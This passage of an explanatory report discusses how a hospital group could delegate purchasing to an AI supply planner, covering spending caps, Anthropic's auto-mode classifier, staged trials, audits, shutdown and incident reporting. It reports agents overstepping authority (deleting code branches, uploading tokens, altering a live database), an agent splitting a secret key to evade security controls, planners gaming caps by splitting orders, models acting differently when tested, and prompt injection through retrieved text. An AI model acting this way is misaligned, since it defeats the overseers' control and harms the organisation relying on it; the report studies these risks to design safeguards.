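The rule is a good standard for a hospital's caps, although it applies only to brokers. The ordering system should reject an order over the cap, not just report it. The hospital should control the cap, so that neither the planner nor its vendor can raise it. It also matters where orders are checked. Knight had controls at earlier stages, but not enough at the router, the last step before orders reached the market. A hospital would have the same weakness if it tested the planner's proposals but never compared them with the orders that actually reach suppliers.

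### Instructions are not enough

The simplest way to limit a language-model planner is to tell it the limits. The group should do this, if only to keep the planner from wasting time on plans the ordering system will reject. But the planner may misinterpret an instruction or lose track of it.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes how a limit set in conversation can be lost. If a user tells the agent not to publish any changes, the software that checks its actions treats this as a boundary. But in a long session, the program condenses the earlier conversation to save space, which can remove the message that set the boundary. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action, because the program applies such rules whatever the conversation contains.

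Outsiders can also influence how an agent reads its instructions. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that an attacker has to deceive employees to manipulate them, and companies train their staff to resist this. Anyone who can put text in front of an AI agent, such as in a document it retrieves, may be able to steer it. He adds that people tend to say when they are unsure, while AI systems write about as fluently whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. This is another reason to base escalation on facts such as the age of the stock data.

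Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from people who use AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent carrying out a task in a way its user had not wanted, including by overstepping the authority the user had granted. People post about their worst experiences, so these numbers don't show how often this happens. In the survey of 73 users, the failures that people rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice, which weakens any limit that relies on someone watching.

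Anthropic, which builds agents, keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a remote code store. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes each incident to overeagerness, meaning the model took initiative in a way the user hadn't intended.

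These incidents suggest that an agent can exceed its authority while working on the task its user set, so the group shouldn't assume that a hospital's supply planner with a harmless goal will stay within its limits. The incidents come from programming work, though, so they don't show how such a planner would behave.

So the limits belong in the systems the planner uses to act. The purchasing account blocks spending above $50,000 in 12 hours. The planner's login can't open patients' records, and only staff can edit the list of suppliers. These limits hold whether the planner has misunderstood its instructions, forgotten them or followed someone else's. They fail if the planner can get around them. If it can send emails, for example, it could ask a supplier for 5,000 boxes of gloves without using the ordering system. The group therefore has to list every tool the planner can use and remove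 any it doesn't need.

System limits can test only what a computer can read from a record. A limit of 100 boxes can stop an order for 101, but it can't check whether a ward that orders 80 needs them. An organisation needs a person or a second AI model to judge questions of this kind.

### Anthropic's automatic check

Claude Code's auto mode, which replaced most of its approval prompts, puts each action through a series of steps that combine fixed rules with a second AI model. It is a useful working example because Anthropic has published so much about it.

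1. Fixed rules come first. If the user or their employer has written a rule that allows, blocks or requires approval for an action, the program normally applies it immediately.
2. The program lets through actions that only read information, and changes to files in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones. A programmer can usually inspect and undo such changes later.
3. The second model, the classifier, judges everything else.
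4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026 almost half of active users of the command-line version had written fixed rules that allowed shell commands without a prompt, and that many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. Auto mode sets aside the very broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The hospital group can expect its own staff to widen limits for convenience in the same way, which is another reason to let only the board widen them.

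The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secret data to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. Like the forbidden actions in the hospital's mandate, these prohibitions are meant to take the decision away from software that someone might manipulate.

Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, and most of what the agent has read, from the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. An agent might write that an action is safe because the user approved something similar earlier, and a classifier that read this might allow the action on that basis. A hospital could do the same by having its check compare a proposed transfer with the stock records and ignore the planner's reasons for it.

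The classifier has a quick first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flags. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of an agent going too far. Adding the second stage produced the rates given earlier, 0.4% false blocks and 17% misses. Anthropic chose to use both stages because constant false alarms would make the product tiresome to use. A hospital could choose differently for each kind of plan. It might accept the extra misses for gloves, but skip the second stage for scarce drugs and send everything the first stage flags to a pharmacist. With 200 transfers a month (an invented figure) and similar error rates, that would mean about 17 unnecessary referrals, which a pharmacist could easily handle.

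Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some work, for instance, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. Mandates should therefore name the actions they permit, because an instruction like "Keep the wards supplied" could seem to authorise almost anything.

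If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the program asks the user to approve actions again. The limit of twenty catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones, since any permitted action resets the count of consecutive blocks. These limits suit a programmer's session but not the number of actions a hospital's planner might take in a month. If the planner took 50,000 actions a month (also invented) and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, the 200 false blocks would needlessly return control to people ten times a month under a limit of twenty. The group would have to set a limit that fits its volume, such as a daily count well above the usual number of blocks.

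Handing control back also requires someone to be there to take it. When nobody is present, the first version of the program shuts down once the agent reaches the limit, according to Anthropic's engineering account. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. Stopping is safer if the planner might be looking for a way round its limits, but it could leave a van booked with nothing to carry. Continuing avoids that but gives the planner more chances to get round the limits. The hospital group could stop the planner from starting new plans and let it finish or cancel those already under way.

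*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's original announcement, warned that the check could let risky actions through if the user's intention was ambiguous or the classifier knew too little about the user's systems. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested it with artificial attacks. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from its agent unprompted, so 7% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work.

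The classifier is a Claude model, like the agent it checks, so the two may share some blind spots. It caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers described earlier, but a hospital that adopts an automatic check should still keep its spending caps, because they don't depend on anyone's judgement.

### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, one of the first government frameworks written specifically for AI agents. This voluntary guidance recommends that organisations assess and limit risks beforehand by choosing suitable uses and restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also recommends that people remain meaningfully accountable, which includes deciding when an agent needs human approval. The framework calls for technical controls and testing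 throughout an agent's life, and for information and training that help users act responsibly.

The hospital's mandate covers most of this but includes nothing to inform users. A nurse who finds no gloves on Friday needs to know that a planner orders them, that she can report a mistake, and whom to call. One more line in the mandate, giving the contact and requiring a notice in each stockroom, would fix that.

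Singapore's framework applies to any kind of agent and lets each organisation choose its own limits and how firmly to enforce them. The American market access rule is binding but covers a single activity. It also lets a broker choose its own thresholds, but the broker's systems must reject orders that exceed them. A hospital could follow the framework in good faith and still repeat Knight's mistake by writing down a sensible limit that no system enforces. It would do well to use the framework to decide what its mandate should cover, and to have its systems block any action that exceeds a cap, as the rule requires of brokers.

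## Trials, audits and withdrawing the authority

Spending caps limit what a bad plan can cost, but they don't show whether the planner makes good plans. The hospital group can learn that only by watching the planner work, and must do so before it stops checking its plans. It can widen the planner's authority in stages, and write down beforehand what would move the planner up or back a stage.

### Four stages

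In a shadow run, the planner makes plans, but the hospitals carry out the ones their clerks make. Next, the planner's plans go ahead once people have approved them. The group then lets the planner carry out its safest class of plans without approval, such as glove orders at one hospital, and people read a sample afterwards. After that, the group adds other sites and classes one at a time. The thresholds in this table are invented.

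| Stage | Who decides on each plan | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Clerks | After a month, judges who don't know who made each plan rate the planner's at least as highly, and find no severe error |
| Prior approval | A person, on the planner's proposal | After three months, fewer than 1% of proposed glove orders were bad and none severely so. Staff have tested the stop. |
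| Safest class alone | The planner, for glove orders at one hospital | After three more months, audits find fewer than 1% bad orders and no severe failure |
| Wider delegation | The planner, for each class that has passed | Each new class or site starts with prior approval |

A shadow run is safe because the planner's plans are not carried out. How often the planner and the clerks agree is a poor guide to quality, though it is the easiest thing to measure. Both may have read the same wrong stock figure, and when they disagree, either could be right. Two experienced buyers should therefore judge the disagreements, without knowing who made which plan, and a random sample of the agreements.

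Shadow runs also hide errors that build up. If the planner orders slightly too few gloves every week, the clerk's order still refills the shelf, so the planner starts the next week from a stock level that its own orders would not have produced. In live use, the shortfalls could add up until the ward ran out.

The trial happens under prior approval, while a person can still stop a bad plan. The group has to count every bad plan the planner proposes during the trial. Ten bad transfers that a pharmacist stopped did no harm, but they count against the planner because they would have gone ahead without her. The bad transfers she missed also count, and the group can estimate their number from her catch rate.

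Some events should send a class of plans back to prior approval at once:

- a severe failure, or a near miss that did no harm only by luck
- any action outside the mandate, even a harmless one
- an error rate in the audits above the agreed level
- a new model, new tools or a major change to the planner's instructions
- a change in conditions, such as a shortage of the item
- overdue audits or missing logs, because nobody then knows how well the planner is doing.

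The group should return the planner to prior approval first and investigate afterwards. If the alarm was false, the group has lost only some of its clerks' time. But the triggers can be too sensitive. If one wrong glove size were enough to restore prior approval, a planner that makes 10,000 plans a month (an invented number) would hardly ever leave it, and staff would soon learn not to report small mistakes.

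The supply team gains from the planner's speed, so it should not decide when the planner gets more authority or whether a failure was severe. The planner's vendor has the same conflict of interest. Only the board may widen the mandate, and it should get its evidence from people outside the supply team, such as internal auditors or the chief pharmacist.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the planner makes *n* independent plans, each with a chance *p* of a severe failure. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

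(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e raised to the power −*np*. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The earlier estimate of misplaced plans uses what statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* clean plans, the group can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*.

The group therefore needs 30,000 plans without a severe failure to show that the planner's severe failure rate is below one in 10,000. At the invented rate of 10,000 plans a month, that takes three months. Even then, the trial can't rule out a rate just below one in 10,000, which would mean about one severe failure a month.

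Ruling out an average of one severe failure a month takes three months without one, and ruling out an average of one a year takes three years without one, whether the planner makes 10,000 plans a month or 100,000. A busier planner can show a lower failure rate per plan sooner, but it also has more chances to fail.

If one severe failure occurs, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The group would then need about 47,000 plans, or nearly five months, to support the same claim. People who want the trial to end may blame the failure on a typing error in the stock records and leave it out of the count, but that would be justified only if the planner would never be given records with another typing error.

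The strength of a clean record also depends on how many failures the checks catch. If they catch 60% of severe failures, 30,000 plans with no known failure provide only as much evidence as 18,000 plans would with perfect checks, and the upper limit on the severe failure rate is about one in 6,000. The record is also much better evidence about common plans, such as those for gloves, than about rare ones. With 200 scarce-drug transfers a month (also an invented figure), three months produce only 600, so their failure rate could still be as high as one in 200.

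### When past plans stop being a guide

The rule of three assumes that future plans will be like the ones in the trial. A model update can break that assumption, even if the vendor describes it as minor. Restarting the whole trial after every update would keep the planner on trial permanently, so the group needs a quicker check. It can run the new version on last month's cases, have people examine every plan that differs from the old version's, and require prior approval for new plans until that review is finished. The group can't add the new version's plans to the old version's total.

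Conditions also change after a trial. A trial from March to May includes no winter flu season and perhaps no drug shortage, so three clean months don't show how the planner would perform in January. Staff also know during a trial that the board is interested, and may correct stock counts more carefully than they will a year later.

The calculation is least reliable when failures are related. Suppose a shared flaw either ruins a whole month's plans or leaves them all sound. Three months then provide three independent observations, not 30,000, and three clean months are compatible with a 63% chance that any given month will be ruined. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 25 years. No trial can show that in time, so the group has to rely on caps and fast detection. It can also look for shared flaws by giving a test copy of the planner faulty data, such as a stock count with an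 extra zero, data that omits a site, or last week's data.

Finally, a planner may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a shadow run gives them an easy clue because the goods they order never arrive. Even without any intent to deceive, a planner may be less cautious outside tests if its training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests. The best protection is to choose plans for audit at random after the planner has carried them out, when it can no longer treat them differently.

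### What sampling can find

Suppose, again with invented figures, that auditors read 300 of the planner's 10,000 monthly plans, chosen at random. If a share *p* of the plans is bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad plan is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

| Share of plans that are bad | Bad plans a month | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% |
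| 0.01% | 1 | 3% |

An audit of this size will almost certainly detect a common fault but probably miss a rare one. To have a 95% chance of finding a bad plan when 0.1% are bad, auditors would have to read about 3,000 plans a month, nearly a third of the total. If they keep reading 300, they will reach the same chance after ten months, by which time about 100 bad plans will have been carried out. These figures also assume that auditors recognise every bad plan they read. If they recognise 60%, the chances in the first two rows fall to about 84% and 16%.

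Chance also affects the trigger for moving the planner down. If exactly 1% of plans are bad, a monthly sample of 300 contains three bad plans on average, but more than three in about one month in three. A rule that moves the planner down whenever the monthly sample exceeds 1% would therefore often do so by chance. Seven or more bad plans would occur by chance in only about 3% of months, so the group could act on that number immediately and use a full quarter's results to judge smaller excesses.

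Auditors can find more of the rare failures by choosing plans where they expect them. They might check the largest orders, plans involving a new supplier or an unusual combination of items, and plans just inside a limit, such as transfers that leave a site with exactly three weeks' stock. A cluster of plans just below a cap may mean that the planner has started to split orders to stay under it.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 plans are large, unusual or near a limit, and that they include 5 of the month's 10 bad plans. If the auditors read 100 of those 500 and 200 of the rest, their chance of finding at least one bad plan is about 70%, compared with 26% if they read 300 plans chosen at random. If all 10 bad plans are instead among the ordinary ones, the chance falls to 19%. The auditors also can't estimate the overall error rate from the targeted plans alone, because they chose those plans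 for being risky. An audit therefore needs both a targeted sample and a random one, and the random sample should include plans that seem not worth checking.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tried delegating prescription renewals to an AI system in stages. The state can temporarily suspend particular rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, whose AI system began handling renewals in January 2026. The system verifies the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

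The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases. Doctors would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI would send renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors would review every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

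The first batch was small for a system that covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It averaged about 1.3 patients per drug. Many drugs could therefore have reached the second phase before a doctor had reviewed any of their renewals. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the signed agreement did not require this. The state later changed the terms so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with approval from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The new terms are much better, but by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a severe error would still leave a possible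 severe error rate of up to 1.2%.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one doctor had found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them instead of recommending renewal.

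The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. Both doctors also relied on the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about a symptom. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has since begun an independent review.

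Interpreting the 9% requires knowing how often two doctors disagree. If they differ on 9% of renewals, the AI is about as good a judge as a typical doctor, but if they differ on 2%, it is considerably worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sensibly calls for companies to publish this comparison every quarter, along with the results that justified each change of phase.

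About three months into the pilot, the state reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, adds that outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal in August 2026, so the pilot had not tested how well the AI works without them. The first term ran until October 2026, and the pilot could continue only if the office extended it. It is unclear whether the office has done so.

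### Who decided in Utah

Doctronic needed the state's approval to move its system to the next phase. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which has relevant expertise, complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that it vets companies' safety plans thoroughly and monitors pilots strictly. The state kept the pilot running but set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

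Utah's newer pilots have clearer tests than the original Doctronic agreement, which named what the company would measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no pass mark. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Nolla Health's acne-treatment pilot, in which doctors must agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions before the state will consider reducing their role. The AI must also catch every "hard stop", a patient who should go straight to a doctor. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10% each month. A doctor chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

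A pass mark is useful only if everyone knows what it measures. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test if judged by its first doctor's opinion (91%) but pass on the more generous measure (97%). The hard-stop test is less reliable when few unsuitable patients turn up. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches them all, it could still miss up to about 26% of such patients in the long run. The state could get a firmer answer by adding made-up patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

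Trial results can also give a company reasons to change its system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors often found it too cautious. That would help patients who wait unnecessarily, but the doctors would not have reviewed the tuned system. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, similarly warns that vendors may be able to make significant changes to a tool with less scrutiny once a customer has accepted it. Utah's officials said they were not rushing to make the system less cautious. A hospital group could go further: if a change means its planner refers decisions to people less often, the group could treat the result as a new version and start a new count.

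### Growing trust in Claude Code

Individual users also give AI systems more authority without a formal trial. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with AI agents, including Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of turns (rounds of work by the agent).

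Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is some evidence that they had not simply stopped paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that on complex tasks the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so some of the caution came from the agent itself.

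But the study measured what users allowed, not how often the agent was right. Users may have approved more because they were tired of prompts, or because the agent improved over time. People who had bad experiences may have quit before their 750th session, leaving mostly those for whom it worked well. Anthropic points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users who changed a setting to suit their preferences.

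More interruptions could mean that users are paying closer attention, that the system is making more mistakes or that the tasks are harder. They could also result from switching approval off, because users who approve each action can simply refuse a bad one, while users who don't have to interrupt to stop it. Users can interrupt only when they notice a problem.

These figures describe an earlier version of the product, since a classifier now checks actions by default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on the website of Anthropic's Claude, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who still goes back to checking each step by hand when Claude works on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what could go wrong and how bad it would be. The article is marketing about satisfied customers, but his reasoning is sound and matches the idea of delegating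 one class of plan at a time.

At the hospital group, trust could grow in the same way if clerks stopped reading glove orders because the last few hundred were fine. Managers can tell whether that trust is justified only by auditing those orders. Anthropic similarly concludes that effective oversight of agents in general will need new ways to monitor them after release. If nobody has audited the glove orders, the clerks' confidence is a reason to start an audit, not to move the planner up a stage.

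### Stopping the planner

If the board withdraws the planner's authority, it will interrupt hundreds of plans. In an invented example, a planner that makes 10,000 plans a month, each taking two days to complete, has about 670 under way at any moment.

Staff must be able to stop the planner even if it doesn't respond to a stop command. They can block its purchasing account and logins so that nothing more it does has any effect. But this doesn't cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted or turn back deliveries already on the road. It can also leave a plan half-finished. If the planner has cancelled Thursday's glove delivery but not yet placed the replacement order, stopping it then leaves the ward worse off than letting it finish.

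Each half-finished plan needs a safe state in which nothing gets worse for several hours if nobody acts. The group should decide in advance how to reach that state from each step.

| Where the plan has stopped | What staff do |
|---|---|
| Glove order not yet sent | Delete it and add the ward to the list for manual orders |
| Old glove order cancelled, new one not placed | Reinstate the old order, or have a buyer place a new one the same day |
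| Implant set on the van | Let the van complete the delivery |
| Scarce vials packed but not sent | Keep them at the sending hospital, at the right temperature, and call a pharmacist |
| Scarce vials on the van | Keep them at the right temperature while a pharmacist decides where they go |

The situation in the second row won't arise if the ordering system blocks cancellations until another supplier has confirmed delivery. Someone still has to work through the 670 open plans, which takes about 56 hours at five minutes each, so the list should start with the plans that could leave a patient without something they need.

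Improvising a way to stop an automated system can make matters worse. When Knight Capital's software was flooding the market with orders in 2012, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. According to the SEC's order, that caused the old, faulty function to run on those servers too. The hospital group should rehearse stopping the planner before it first acts alone, and again after every major software change. Each rehearsal should begin at a random moment, with plans half finished, because a real stop will happen under the same conditions.

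Staff also need to be able to stop the system for one class of plan or at one site. If they can only halt everything, the head of supply may hesitate to act on a suspected problem with linen orders because doing so would delay implants too. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and whoever approves a move up to the next stage should decide whether to restart.

People then have to plan the wards' supplies. If a clerk needs ten minutes to make a plan, 10,000 plans a month take 1,667 hours, which is full-time work for nine or ten clerks. A group that has kept only three clerks could make about a third of its plans by hand. An ordinary stock-control program can handle much of the rest by ordering gloves and linen, leaving the clerks to plan implants and medicines. The group has to set up that program beforehand and keep its own copy of the stock counts and open orders, since it could lose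 the planner and access to the vendor's system on the same day.

The clerks also need practice to keep their skills. Each month they could plan a full day's supplies for a different hospital without the planner, while someone records which orders were late or missing. If they can't keep the wards supplied, the group should treat the drill like a failed audit and move the planner down a stage until the clerks pass.

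## What must be reported, to whom and when

If clerks fail a drill or auditors find a run of bad orders, the hospital group can respond only if someone with the power to act is told. An investigator needs to know how one of the AI planner's plans came about, while the board, as principal, needs to know whether the whole arrangement still works. If the planner is about to empty a pharmacist's shelf, the pharmacist needs to know before the van leaves. Regulators need to know about serious failures, partly because other organisations may use the same planner.

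| Report | Main readers | When |
|---|---|---|
| Plan record | Auditors and investigators | While the planner works |
| Regular summary | The principal | Every month |
| Notice | People whom the plan affects | While they can still object |
| Incident report | An outside authority | Within hours or days of a serious failure |

### The record of each plan

Take the typing error that turned 12 vials into 120 in the sister hospital's stock records. Suppose the drug became scarce too recently to be on the shortage list, and the planner moves ten vials without approval. If a manager later asks it why, it may answer that it moved stock from a well-supplied hospital to one that was running low. That matches the data it had, but it gives the manager no clue to the mistake. A more useful record would look like this, with invented details:

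| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Mandate version | Version 3, with the shortage list of 2 March |
| Planner version | The model, instructions and tools in use that day |
| Inputs | 120 vials at the sister hospital, typed by hand at 9:10; average use of one a week |
| Options considered | Move ten, move four, wait for the supplier, or ask a pharmacist |
| Limits checked | At least three weeks' stock left behind: passed, on a count of 120 |
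| Approval | None needed |
| Actions | Vials released at 14:05 and van booked at 14:20, each confirmed by the system concerned |
| Result | Ten vials arrived on Wednesday. A count on Thursday found two left at the sister hospital. |

This shows an investigator that the stock limit worked as designed but used a wrong number. The group should therefore start checking counts entered by hand, and has no reason to retrain the planner. The mandate version matters because the board may tighten a limit in April. Without it, an auditor who reads a March plan in May could think the plan broke the rules.

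The options the planner considered are the hardest entry to record accurately. Auditors need them because a planner can influence the result by leaving options out, but a language model that lists its alternatives afterwards may make them up. The group can require the planner to submit several candidate plans before it picks one, and have separate software store them all.

The other entries should come from the logs of the stock, ordering and transport systems, with the planner's explanation kept only as a comment. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* describes an OpenAI agent that published a secret access key on the code-sharing site GitHub and split the key into pieces to evade security controls. Nobody should rely on such an agent to report its own actions. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports that the ICO, the UK's data protection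 regulator, has suggested that organisations may need a separate system to monitor their agents.

If the vendor runs the planner, it may hold many of the logs. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) advises businesses to specify in the contract each party's access to records of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the controls in place. A hospital that hasn't agreed this before an accident will have to negotiate for the evidence with a vendor it may hold responsible.

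Missed orders don't appear in plan records, because a planner that fails to order gloves, for example, makes no plan to record. The group can find these omissions with a nightly list of every ward that is below its minimum stock and has no order on the way.

EU law will eventually require part of this. Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that log events automatically throughout their lifetimes. Article 26 requires the organisations that use those systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither duty is in force yet. For most systems, Article 12 states the logs' purposes, such as spotting risks, but not which entries they must contain, so a log that omits the rejected options could comply. Six months is also short for a supply planner, because it may take a year of deliveries to show that one hospital always comes last.

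### The monthly report to the principal

A board will not read 10,000 plan records a month, so it needs a page of figures that would look different if the planner started to go wrong. The report below uses invented figures for the hospital group.

| Figure | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Plans made | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Plans that a person approved first | 620 | 610 |
| Escalations to the duty buyer | 120 | 60 |
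| Plans within 5% of a limit | 90 | 240 |
| Bad plans in a random audit of 300 | 2 | 3 |
| Bad plans in a targeted audit of 100 | 4 | 11 |
| Plans that staff reversed | 41 | 38 |
| Typical time before staff noticed the problem | 9 hours | 31 hours |
| Near misses | 6 | 2 |
| Plans with incomplete records | 0 | 12 |
| Late deliveries at the largest and smallest hospitals | 1% and 4% | 1% and 9% |
| Days on which a ward ran out of something | 5 | 9 |
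| Changes to the model, tools or instructions | None | None reported by the vendor |

May's results are worse than they first appear. Escalations halved, near misses fell from six to two, and the random audit's results hardly changed. But the number of plans close to a limit more than doubled while escalations fell, which suggests that the planner has begun to shape its plans to stay just inside the rules. The targeted audit found nearly three times as many bad plans, and the smallest hospital's deliveries got worse. Staff also took three times as long to notice problems, so they may have reported fewer near misses because they were paying less attention.

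The vendor reported no changes, yet several figures moved sharply in one month. The group should compare the planner versions in the April and May records. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found that firms that use AI safely make sure they know about their suppliers' model updates in advance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Legal 500 suggests listing in the contract the changes that require advance notice, such as a new category of data, a new connection to an outside service or the removal of a confirmation step.

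The 12 incomplete records also need an immediate decision, because missing logs are one of the events that return a class of plans to prior approval regardless of the other figures.

People can improve many of these numbers without making the wards safer. A vendor can tune the planner to escalate less often, staff can stop recording near misses, and a supply manager can ask nurses to work around a bad delivery instead of reversing it. The error rate also depends on how the planner divides its work. If 100 of 10,000 plans are bad, the rate is 1%. If the planner splits each of the 9,900 sound plans in two, the rate falls to about 0.5%, although the same 100 bad plans reach the wards.

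The random audit is harder to game if people outside the supply team choose which plans to audit after the planner has carried them out. The number of days on which a ward ran out of supplies is also harder to game if nurses count them. A planner could still lower that number by overfilling every cupboard, so the board should review it alongside spending and waste. Internal auditors should take the figures from the logs, and the head of supply can add comments but not edit the numbers.

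### Notice to the people affected

A notice is useful if it arrives while the reader can still act on it. Before the van leaves, the pharmacist at the sister hospital needs to know that the planner has scheduled ten vials for pickup, how many will remain, which stock count it used, and whom to call to stop the transfer. A monthly summary would reach her too late to stop it.

Most patients don't care which software ordered the gloves, and if they got a letter about every delivery, they would learn to ignore the letters. But if a doctor has to change a patient's treatment because the planner moved a drug, the patient should hear the real reason and how to challenge the change. The laws on automated decisions require this kind of notice only when the decision is about the person. Article 26 of the EU AI Act will also require employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work,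 and organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them.

Some people affected by an agent never chose to deal with one. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), an executive director at the ICO, gives the example of an agent that looks through a user's contacts to send invitations. Malcolm says that transparency may be difficult if people don't hear about the risks of the permissions they give. The ICO plans to publish guidance on AI agents in spring 2027.

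Public registers give notice to everyone at once. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to publish the results of their impact assessments, and in late 2025 the government also launched a wider register of its AI systems. UK government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The UK requirement is government policy, not statute, and neither country's register covers private companies. Registers help journalists and researchers find out which systems exist, but they don't show what a system did in a particular case, such as a change to one patient's medication.

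### Serious incidents

Duties to report incidents to an outside authority differ mainly in who has to report and what starts the clock.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Not in practice, as the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
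| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisation that uses the system | It identifies a serious incident | Immediately, to the provider first and then the authorities | No, same dates |
| GDPR and UK GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation that controls the data | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
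| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | A safety incident | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

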